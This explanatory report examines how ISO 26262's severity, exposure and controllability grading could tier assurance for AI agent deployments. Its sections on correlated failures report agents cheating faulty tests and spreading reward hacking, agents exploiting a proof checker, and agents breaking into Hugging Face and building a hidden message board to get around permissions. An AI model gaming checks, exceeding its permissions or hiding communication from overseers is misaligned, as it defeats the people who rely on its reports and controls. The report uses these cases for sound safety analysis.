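# Tiering assurance for AI deployments by severity, exposure and human controllability

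## How safety standards match evidence to risk

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning control systems, such as when an airbag fires on an open road, a machine press closes on a hand, or a steering motor pulls the wrong way. Under its standards, the more harm a failure could do, the more work developers must put into preventing it and the more evidence of that work they must show. Engineers use the word "assurance" for both justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the work that produces this confidence.

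Safety standards usually assign each safety function an integrity level, a grade that fixes how rigorously developers must build and check it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). Aviation uses Design Assurance Levels, and the car industry uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). Here, "tier" means any such grade. ISO 26262, the car standard, derives its tier from three ratings: severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely a person is to avert the harm by reacting in time).

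In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI developers should adapt such methods from system safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likens integrity levels to the safety levels that frontier AI companies have set for themselves. People who decide how much evidence an AI deployment needs must also match that evidence to the risk, and must decide whether to require less of it when a human is ready to intervene.

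ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from IEC 61508 and first published it in 2011. The current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Part 10 of its successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), was in draft as of October. The standard is not law in the United States or the European Union, but it has indirect legal weight. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that an American manufacturer facing a liability claim has a much stronger defense if its safety work matched industry best practice.

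### Hazards, hazardous events and safety cases

ISO 26262 gives several ordinary words narrow meanings. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, so a crash that wrecks a car but hurts nobody does not count. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior, which means any departure from the design intent. If a system does what its designers intended but hurts someone because the design was inadequate, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies instead. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, thought the definition of hazard too narrow for cars that use machine learning, because drivers and automation can interact badly even when nothing is broken.

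FAME's *Hazardous event* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated-driving terms, defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with a particular operational situation. For example, steering that pulls to the left is a hazard, and it becomes a hazardous event when the car is travelling at highway speed with oncoming traffic in the next lane. The distinction matters because engineers attach the ratings to the event, and the same fault can be deadly on one road and trivial in a parking lot.

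Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. According to Schildbach, ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of "unreasonable" risk from malfunctions, so developers do not have to eliminate risk entirely. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. The grading scheme settles this social judgment once, in advance, so that each engineering team does not have to argue it again.

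A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It typically starts from a top claim, such as "this system will not steer the car off the road", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests, analyses or field data. Before anyone builds a function, its integrity level sets how much rigor it needs. The safety case comes with the finished system, and the developer must use it to persuade a reviewer that the evidence is enough.

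### From malfunction to grade

A hazard analysis and risk assessment determines the ASIL. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), provides a full public example. Lane centering steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. The analysts assessed a generic version of the system, before any particular design, which is when the standard calls for this step.

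The team first listed the system's 24 functions, from detecting lane markings to requesting steering torque. They then applied seven guidewords to each function to identify ways it could go wrong: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. For example, under "incorrect direction", the system calculates the torque needed to bring the car back to its path but applies it the wrong way. The team identified 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a vehicle-level hazard. In a second analysis, they looked for commands that would be unsafe in a given context and found 48. Merging the two lists left five vehicle-level hazards, including too little steering correction, too much steering correction, and a faulty handover between driver and system.

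Becker and colleagues then built 48 driving scenarios from four variables: speed, type of road, whether the driver is maneuvering, and whether pedestrians are present. They dropped combinations that do not occur, such as very high speed on a local street. For each hazard in each scenario, they worked out what crash would follow and then rated the event. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

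Exposure describes the situation, not how often the fault occurs. At this stage, analysts assume the malfunction has happened and rate what follows. This approach suits software because hardware wears out and fails at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software errors, Schildbach notes, are usually systematic. They come from a wrong specification or a coding bug, and independent teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. Since developers cannot measure software failures as they would random hardware faults, Khlaaf writes, the accepted response is to apply increasingly rigorous techniques as the target level rises.

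Under ISO 26262, a driver's expected reaction lowers a system's grade, but the system's own protections do not. Analysts rate the system as if those protections were absent. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes evaluating the item "without internal safety mechanisms". Becker and colleagues likewise left redundant sensors out of the hazard analysis and brought them in only later, as means of meeting the requirements. A backup sensor or an automatic shutdown inside the system therefore helps a developer satisfy the grade without lowering it. Lowering a tier because a person will probably avert the harm is called credit for human intervention, and ISO 26262 allows it before the design work starts.

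The analysts use the ratings to look up the ASIL for every event, then give each hazard the worst grade it received in any scenario. A hazard graded low in 47 scenarios and D in one is therefore graded D. They then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as preventing the car from leaving its lane because of too little steering correction, and give the goal the same grade. An event graded below the scale needs no safety goal, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020).

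Each requirement that serves a safety goal inherits the goal's grade, and so does each piece of hardware or software that implements the requirement. Anything that serves several goals or requirements takes the highest of their grades. The main way to lower a grade is what ISO calls decomposition. If two redundant elements can each satisfy the same goal and are sufficiently independent of each other, each may carry a lower grade than a single element would.

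### The lookup table

ISO defines an ASIL as one of four levels, with D the most stringent and A the least, that specify which requirements and safety measures a developer must apply. Below A sits QM, for "quality management". QM is not an ASIL. It means that the ordinary quality practice of a competent manufacturer is enough and that the standard adds no particular safety measures. Becker and colleagues reproduce the table from Part 3 of the standard:

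| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach gives a shortcut that reproduces every cell by adding the three class numbers, S + E + C. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and 6 or less gives QM. If any rating is zero, the sum does not apply and the result is QM.

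Half of the 36 combinations in the table are rated QM. Eight are rated A, six B and three C, and only one, the worst on all three counts, is rated D. Because the pattern is additive, a one-class change in controllability has the same effect as a one-class change in severity. A probably fatal event that drivers can normally control (S3, E4, C2) therefore gets the same ASIL C as a survivable one that they mostly cannot (S2, E4, C3), though it is debatable whether the two deserve the same amount of engineering.

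Becker and colleagues analyze a case in which a car is traveling at between 100 and 130 kilometers per hour on a divided highway when its lane-centering system fails to steer enough. The car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. Severity is S3 because the occupants could die. Exposure is E4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in this kind of driving. Controllability is C3 because the analysts assumed that the driver had stopped paying attention and so could not take over at once. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives a grade of ASIL D.

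The grade depends on the judgment about the driver even when the road, the speed and the crash stay the same. If drivers could normally control the car (C2), the sum falls to 9 and the grade to C. If they could do so simply (C1), the sum is 8 and the grade is B. At C0 the sum would be 7, which would give ASIL A, but the rule about zeros makes the event QM instead. The expected human response can therefore move a potentially fatal event in an everyday driving situation from the top grade in the standard to no special requirements. For the hazard in this example, the study's analysts assigned ASIL D where the driver may have disengaged and ASIL B where the system keeps the driver engaged.

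The ASIL substantially changes what the standard recommends. Salay and colleagues give the example of independent parallel redundancy, in which a second channel does the same job separately. The software part of the standard highly recommends it at ASIL D but makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B.

### Reading a grade

Becker and colleagues state that a hazard of the highest severity can be rated ASIL A or QM, and that this "does not indicate that the hazard is any less severe". The low rating means that the situation is rare or that someone will probably deal with it. In the table, an S3 event in a very rare situation (E1) that drivers can normally control (C2) is QM, although it could kill. The ASIL measures how much care the developer owes after allowing for circumstances and other people's reactions, not how bad a failure would be. *Risk Management Core* (2023) makes the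 related criticism that ISO 26262 describes risk only implicitly, through the three ratings, and merges risk reduction and system integrity into a single grade. The grade alone does not show which of the ratings lowered it.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some typical ratings: inadvertent airbag deployment and some kinds of unwanted braking, acceleration or self-steering are ASIL D; failures of brake lights or of front and rear cameras are ASIL B; and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A.

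The grade applies to a function in a context rather than to a product, so the same hazard can carry different grades in different systems. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that turns without any command from the driver. If a brake fault causes the turn, the driver can presumably still steer to correct it, so the event is more controllable and the ASIL may be lower. A steering fault could move the car in exactly the same way, but the ASIL may be higher because the driver may be unable to steer back on course.

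Suppliers sell chips and software as "ASIL D", meaning that the component can meet assumed requirements at that level. ISO calls this ASIL capability. Whether a car needs such a component depends on what the component does in the car. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) similarly attributes the risk of large language models to the context of use and the depth of integration, not to the model itself.

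The lookup is mechanical once the ratings exist, but assigning the ratings still takes a good deal of expert judgment, even with the aids engineers have built. The German automotive industry association publishes tables of exposure values for common driving situations, and SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial projects, all concerning unintended drive force, and had two functional-safety engineers review each one. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. That agreement is respectable, but it probably overstates the method's consistency because the reviewers were checking work that other certified engineers had already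 done. Two teams starting from scratch might well differ more.

Wu and colleagues then had nine language models, including GPT-5.5, produce the ratings from a description of each scenario. The models gave plausible accounts of what could go wrong but rated the risk poorly. On macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, the best results were 0.261 for the ASIL, 0.514 for severity and 0.216 for controllability. Misjudged controllability was a major source of wrong grades in the error analysis. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning first made them underrate risk more often, raising the share of events with a true grade of A, B or C that they rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. Some of the shortfall may reflect industry conventions that the models had seen in only three examples per prompt. The reference ratings are also engineers' judgments, and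 no drivers were tested, so the scores measure how well the models agree with engineers about what drivers would do.

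## Severity and exposure

Severity has the firmest definition of the three ratings because it draws on a medical scale. To sort harm into classes, ISO (2018) suggests the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades single injuries from 0 (none) to 6 (extremely critical or fatal). An AIS 3 injury is severe but does not threaten life, and at AIS 5 survival is uncertain. An annex to the standard gives these limits and examples:

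| Class | Harm | Chance of injury | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | Less than 10% for any injury | Light grazing damage |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than 10% for AIS 1–6 | Car hits a tree side-on at very low speed |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than 10% for AIS 3–6 | The same crash at low speed |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than 10% for AIS 5–6 | The same crash at medium speed |

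An event belongs to the highest severity class whose threshold it meets. A chance of just over one in ten that someone suffers an injury they may not survive is enough for S3, so an event can be S3 even if death is unlikely.

Analysts may combine several injuries, which can put an event in a higher class than any one injury would. But S3 is the highest class, so a crash that kills one driver gets the same rating as a coach crash that kills fifty passengers. This limit matters little in the car industry, where a malfunction in one vehicle rarely kills more than a few people. ISO also lets analysts rate purely material damage S0, however expensive it is.

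### Severity beyond a single crash

Industries with larger accidents use severity scales that extend to worse outcomes. The example risk graph in IEC 61508 has four consequence classes: minor injury; serious permanent injury or one death; the death of several people; and very many people killed. A single death is therefore in the second-lowest class, whereas ISO 26262 puts it in the top one. Aviation guidance in Europe and the United States separates "hazardous" failures, which may kill a small number of occupants, from "catastrophic" ones, which cause multiple deaths and usually destroy the aircraft.

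The extra classes matter because they carry stricter targets. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* roughly equates the highest automotive level with one failure in 100 million hours and the highest aviation level with one in a billion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the same one-in-a-billion limit per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

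An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, or that shut down a power grid in winter, could kill far more people than a plane crash. One way to cover such events is to extend the car standard's arithmetic. ISO spaces both the exposure classes (E1 to E4) and the controllability classes (C1 to C3) a factor of ten apart, so adding the class numbers is roughly like adding logarithms. An AI scale could add one severity class for every tenfold increase in deaths, with S4 for about ten, S5 for about a hundred and S6 for about a thousand.

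Suppose a failure could kill a thousand people, but only in a very rare situation (E1) that people could easily control (C1). On ISO's scale the ratings add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which gives QM. On the extended scale the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B. If people could do little to stop the harm (C3), ISO's scale would give ASIL A and the extended one ASIL D. The extension treats one accident with a thousand deaths as being as bad as a thousand accidents with one death each. That is probably too lenient, since the public and some regulators regard the single disaster as worse.

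Counting deaths also misses most of what AI systems are likely to get wrong. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance for organizations that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act over many steps. The law firm Baker McKenzie's (2026) summary of that guidance lists risks including unauthorized or biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Rajah & Tann Asia, another law firm, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production codebase, the live code behind a company's service. ISO 26262 would put all of these at S0 if nobody is physically hurt. An AI scale therefore needs classes for economic loss and for harm to rights and institutions, such as wrongly denying people benefits or corrupting an election roll.

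### Whether different harms can share a scale

An organization with a limited assurance budget has to decide which deployments get most of it, so some common ordering of harms is hard to avoid. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* uses the simplest approach, a single impact rating with three levels. An application is "high impact" if its failures could have severe consequences for safety, reliability or compliance. The rating is easy to use, but a regulatory breach and a fatal design error can get the same label, so the label does not show which one the assessors had in mind.

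A numerical severity scale would require someone to decide how much lost money or how many wrongful arrests would be as bad as one death, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Some harms also lack a natural unit. Assessors can count the people wrongly refused a benefit and ask whether the decision can be reversed, but they have no comparable count for lost trust in the courts. Ziosi and colleagues report significant conceptual and practical difficulties in putting harms to fundamental rights into risk-management terms. They add that frontier AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which suit such harms poorly because tests of a model's performance may not reveal them.

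According to Ziosi and colleagues, risk-management standards call for comparable scales but do not require a single number, and they include warnings that scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is a workable precedent. It has separate ratings for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm, each from negligible to severe. An AI scheme could likewise rate injury, economic loss, and harm to rights and institutions separately, then base the severity class on the worst rating.

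Severity classes still require comparing different kinds of harm, because whoever writes the class descriptions has to decide that a "severe" privacy breach deserves as much assurance as a "severe" injury. But the comparison is coarser, others can read and dispute it, and nobody has to put a monetary value on a life to grade a data leak.

### Two ways to rate exposure

ISO lets analysts estimate exposure from the share of operating time that a vehicle spends in the hazardous situation or from how often the situation arises:

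| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 (low) | Less than 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 (medium) | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 (high) | More than 10% | Almost every drive |

E0 is for situations too unlikely to analyze, such as an airplane landing on the highway. The consultancy Kugler Maag notes that analysts often assume a passenger car operates for 400 hours a year. On that assumption, an E4 situation occurs for more than 40 hours a year and an E2 situation for less than four.

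The two methods can give different ratings. Drivers spend under 1% of their time reversing but do it on almost every trip, so ISO's tables rate reversing E2 by duration and E4 by frequency. For a potentially fatal event that drivers can hardly control, that means ASIL B by duration and ASIL D by frequency.

ISO considers frequency a more appropriate measure of exposure than duration when a fault already exists and causes the hazardous event soon after the situation begins. Many AI flaws fit that description. A model that misreads a certain kind of instruction has the flaw from release, and the danger depends on how often such instructions arrive, however briefly each takes to process. For devices that act only on demand, such as airbags, ISO multiplies how often the situation occurs by how long a fault can go unnoticed. The same calculation would suit an AI safeguard such as a filter for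 dangerous requests, which might be broken for months before anyone sends such a request.

Predicting exposure is one of the harder parts of setting an ASIL, according to *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014), and ISO's example tables can give values that are too high or too low. In *Classification of the probability of exposure to hazardous scenarios according to ISO26262*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2023) checked two exposure ratings against records from connected Ford vehicles. Engineers had rated driving with a nearly empty battery E2, but four months of data from 17,870 vehicles supported the lower rating, E1. For driving fast on underinflated tires, records from 678 vehicles showed 2.81 such trips per vehicle per year, which matched the E2 that some engineers had chosen. AI companies can log every action a deployed agent takes, so they should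 be able to measure exposure at least this well.

Developers also have a motive to rate exposure low, since a higher ASIL costs more. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* describes constant pressure in the car industry towards lower grades. ISO counters this in part by telling analysts to choose the higher class when in doubt and warning them against dividing situations too finely, since a common situation may be split into ten that each look rare. A company could do the same with an AI agent by rating refunds to new customers on weekends separately from those on weekdays, even though the hazard in both cases is a mistaken refund.

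*Deriving a representative variant* treats exposure as independent of a system's technical design, because all variants of a car are driven on the same roads in the same weather. This working assumption of the car standard fits agents badly, because an agent partly chooses its own situations. It decides which tools to call and which websites to visit, and a more capable version may take on tasks that an earlier one would have abandoned. Exposure measured for one version may therefore not apply to the next.

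### Many copies and one flaw

Clause 6.4.3.6 of ISO 26262 Part 3 forbids analysts to consider the number of vehicles equipped with a system when they estimate exposure. According to a note, the estimate assumes that every vehicle has the system. The rule is meant to block the argument that exposure is low because only some vehicles carry the system, but it also gives a system in ten million cars the same exposure class as one in ten thousand.

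This rule is reasonable for cars. Each buyer deserves the same protection however many other people bought the model, and although cars of one model share software, they have different drivers and travel on different roads in different weather. With AI, however, a company can go from ten copies of a system to a hundred thousand without building anything new, and those copies may all be reading the same web page.

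Take an error rate of one harmful mistake per million actions, and agents that each perform 200 actions a day. The expected number of mistakes is the number of agents × actions per agent per day × error rate × days:

- With 10 agents, 10 × 200 × 0.000001 × 365 = 0.73 mistakes a year.
- With 100,000 agents, 100,000 × 200 × 0.000001 × 365 = 7,300 mistakes a year, or 20 a day.

If the agents in both deployments spend the same share of their time in hazardous situations, ISO's method gives the deployments the same exposure class, even though the second deployment will cause ten thousand times as many mistakes. ISO spaces its classes a factor of ten apart, so that difference equals four classes, one more than the distance from E1 to E4.

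The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. If they are independent, the large deployment has about 20 on a typical day, and its owner can plan for them. But suppose the flaw causes mistakes only under some shared condition, such as a corrupted file that every agent reads, and all 100,000 agents then fail once each. The average of 7,300 a year would correspond to one such event about every 14 years, and testing would probably not reveal the flaw beforehand. The severity rating would need to reflect the harm from 100,000 simultaneous mistakes, which assessors would miss if they rated one agent's mistake at a time. Car safety analysis has a similar gap. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require analysts to examine how separate hazards relate or to quantify the net risk of the whole system.

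### Evidence that agents fail together

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether one agent's misconduct makes another's more likely. Across 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents running on six frontier models each had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

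When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

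Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If failures were independent, these two rates would be about the same. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread, keeping the share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds.

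Agents can also fail together without seeing each other. In another of Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the instructions, stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A company that unknowingly puts a sentence with this effect into the standard instructions for all its agents could therefore raise the failure rate of every copy at once.

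The size of these effects may not carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most experiments. When the network agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Results also differed sharply between models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The results therefore cannot be used as a general correlation rate for AI agents, but they are strong evidence against assuming that the rate is zero.

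Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted a cheater. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. tbreak reports that one agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Some agents audited the fakes and filed complaints without human prompting, so not every agent took part in the cheating, but the speed of the spread left little time for a person to notice and respond.

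Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes spread from agent to agent from spread through a shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website that many agents use. Anderson's main example of agent-to-agent spread is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents that found each other were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident does not show how easily a well-behaved agent would have joined in.

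*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* observes that the diversity of human operators gives some assurance against a fleet-wide failure. That diversity also makes testing every operator in depth too expensive, whereas engineers can test one piece of software thoroughly and apply the result to all its copies. Uniformity therefore helps when testing finds the flaws, but it is a serious liability when testing misses one. A company could regain some diversity by running different models side by side, although Vaid's results suggest that the choice of models would matter a good deal.

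### Measuring exposure for AI

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* suggests reading exposure as the frequency or scale of use across users and processes. This fixes the fleet-size problem in principle, but the framework's risk matrix combines only autonomy and impact, so exposure has no effect on the final level. A usable scheme needs quantities that someone can count. Four are good candidates:

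| Measure | What to count | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | Actions by all copies that could cause the harm if they went wrong | How often the hazardous situation arises |
| Permissions held | Consequential things the agent's credentials allow, such as paying, deleting or publishing | Which hazardous situations are possible |
| Users reached | People whose money, data or rights the system can affect | How many people a shared failure could hurt |
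| Systems touched | Systems the agent can change, and others that depend on them | How far one failure could spread |

Only the first measures exposure alone, as ISO defines it. The number of users and connected systems also affects how bad a fleet-wide failure would be, so assessors should avoid accidentally counting the same fact under both severity and exposure.

Suppose 3% of an agent's actions change payment records. Under ISO's share-of-time limits, this is E3 at any deployment size, but it means 60 payment changes a day for the 10 agents in the earlier calculation and 600,000 for the 100,000 agents. An AI scheme could set the initial class from the share and raise it as the volume grows. It should not lower the class for small volumes, because that would bring back the discount that ISO's clause rules out and give customers of a small deployment less protection than customers of a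 large one.

One objection is that nobody can know the exposure of a general-purpose model in advance. A lane-centering system only steers a car, but the same language model might draft a poem or configure a hospital network. Ziosi and colleagues note that general-purpose systems do not fit easily into one category, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature because a model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems around it. Companies may also describe their systems in ways meant to get them placed in a lower category. After release, information about where models are used is limited, and much of it comes from voluntary reports and surveys.

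This is a strong objection to giving a model one exposure rating for all purposes, but a weaker objection to rating a particular deployment, whose owner decides what the system may do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* tells organizations to choose suitable use cases and to set limits and permissions before deployment. Baker McKenzie describes this approach as restricting an agent's tools, permissions, operating environment and scope of action. For example, an agent without payment credentials should not be able to make a mistaken payment, whatever else the underlying model can do. Car engineers do something similar when they confine self-driving cars to sunny, dry places, an example from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*.

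Restricting an agent's permissions limits exposure only if the agent cannot get around the restrictions. Anderson recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, agents used a compromised internal package manager to set up a hidden message board, a channel nobody had meant to give them. A deployer who claims a lower exposure class because of restricted permissions should therefore have to show that the agent cannot bypass them.

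Second, a flaw in a model can affect many deployments at once. A thousand companies might each run a small, well-confined agent and correctly rate its exposure as low, even though all the agents depend on the same model and would fail on the same input. None of the companies can see the total exposure. The model's developer is best placed to estimate it, so the developer would have to rate exposure across all the deployments it supplies, in addition to each deployer's own rating.

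## Controllability and the person expected to intervene

ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with help from external measures. Becker and colleagues note that these people can include passengers and people near the vehicle, such as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition that mentions only the driver. The broader definition suits AI agents better, because the person best placed to stop a mistaken payment may be a bank clerk or the recipient rather than the employee who started the agent.

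External measures are protections outside the system under analysis, such as a guard rail. They can support a controllability rating, unlike the system's own protections. For a payment agent, a bank's one-day hold on large transfers would count because it gives people more time to react.

The standard's annex gives rough limits for each class:

| Class | Description | Share of drivers or others able to avoid the harm |
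|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure; the event is at most a distraction |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

C3 covers any failure that fewer than nine in ten drivers would handle. A failure that eight in ten would handle gets the same rating as one that nobody could, so the tier isn't reduced even though a person would usually avert the harm.

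### Where the rating comes from

Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, traces "controllability" to control theory, where since the 1960s it has meant the ability to steer a system from one state to another using permitted inputs, a property of the system alone. The car industry's meaning goes back to DRIVE, a set of European research projects of the early 1990s, which used the term for the chance that the person in harm's way would bring the situation under control. DRIVE had five categories, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable".

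For the percentages in the table, ISO assumes a driver who is fit to drive (not tired, for example), holds a license and obeys the law, including the duty to take care around other road users. Schildbach summarizes this as an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. Analysts must still allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so Becker and colleagues rated some lane-centering failures as if the driver had stopped watching the road.

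Monkhouse identifies three further unstated assumptions in the industry. The first is that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it, which comes from the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. The second is that a driver who is constantly steering and braking also knows what the car and the surrounding traffic are doing. The third is that a faulty system can switch itself off and leave the driver with an ordinary car. All three held for most of the last century, and an organization that borrows the C classes for AI agents needs to check whether similar assumptions hold for its own agents and supervisors. No license is widely required for supervising an agent, and the supervisor is usually not doing the task that the agent has taken over.

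### Demonstrating a class

ISO provides a table of example situations with the driver action that would avoid harm in each. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) points out that it is less clear how an analyst should build the evidence for a chosen rating. Monkhouse reports that the industry relies heavily on experts, who combine their knowledge of a feature with their experience of how vehicles handle. Monkhouse thinks this is defensible for conventional cars because they have changed slowly and the driver's controls have stayed much the same for a century. The CAST project gives this view some support, because the results of its vehicle hazard simulations correlated with ratings experts had made beforehand at their desks. Nobody has comparably long experience with people supervising AI agents, so expert judgment deserves less weight there.

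The alternative is to test people. RESPONSE 3's *Code of practice for developing advance driver assistance systems*, developed through research funded by the European Commission, gave manufacturers a method they could adopt voluntarily. Before it, they had no clear targets for how drivers should interact with such systems. EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), the code's successor for automated driving, notes that technical limits and liability issues held back early driver assistance. *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), a commentary on the older code, explains that it emphasizes controllability because the safety argument for driver assistance typically ends with the driver being responsible, so the driver must be able to take control from a malfunctioning system.

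In a RESPONSE 3 trial, ordinary drivers face the failure unexpectedly on a test track or in a similar setting. The experimenters record whether each driver avoids a crash. They cannot stage real crashes, so they may use soft targets or check whether the driver reacted early and strongly enough to have avoided a collision. For C2, the code's example requires at least 20 valid runs, all successful.

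Twenty successes out of 20 prove less than they seem to. If a share *s* of all drivers can control the failure, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all succeed is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *s*ⁿ. By convention, a perfect trial supports a given *s* at 95% confidence if a population with that success rate would produce such a result no more than 5% of the time. The number of drivers needed is therefore:

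*n* = log(0.05) / log(*s*)

With *s* = 0.90, this gives 28.4, so the trial needs 29 drivers. With *s* = 0.99, it needs 299. Solving for *s* with 20 drivers gives 0.86.

| Perfect trial | Success rate supported at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if 99% of drivers can cope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 82% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 75% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | 5% |

The code rounds the 86% down to 85% and accepts it for C2, even though C2 starts at 90%. This is a practical compromise, since 86% is a cautious lower bound and the true rate after 20 straight successes is probably higher. To show at the usual confidence level that 90% of drivers can cope, a developer would need nine more straight successes. One failure among the 20 drivers would reduce the lower bound to 78%, and a trial with one failure needs 46 drivers to support 90%.

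Repeating a trial until it passes also makes a wrong pass more likely. If only 85% of drivers can control a failure, the correct class is C3, and a 20-driver trial will wrongly pass it about 4% of the time. If the developer runs five trials and reports only the best, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 18%. Anyone who accepts such evidence should ask how many trials the developer ran.

According to the code, proving C1 statistically takes too much effort. As the last row of the table shows, even if exactly 99% of drivers can cope, a 299-driver trial will almost always include at least one who fails. Experts therefore commonly decide whether a failure is C1 or C2. This is a concern because, compared with C3, C1 lowers the tier by two grades and C2 by only one, so the larger reduction is based on the weaker kind of evidence.

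Shinde and colleagues make the same statistical point about the rate at which a driverless car reaches a safe state by itself. They consider a success rate on its own indefensible and assign classes by the lower confidence bound. They also require the developer to report the operating conditions, the time available, the definition of failure and the sample size. Human trials should meet the same requirements.

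### Testing people who supervise AI

Human trials are in some ways easier to run for AI than for cars. A company can plant mistakes in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, without a test track or any risk of injury. But showing 299 planted mistakes to one reviewer tests only that reviewer, whereas the car trial tests different drivers and surprises each only once. A reviewer who has just caught a planted mistake is also likely to be more alert for the next one.

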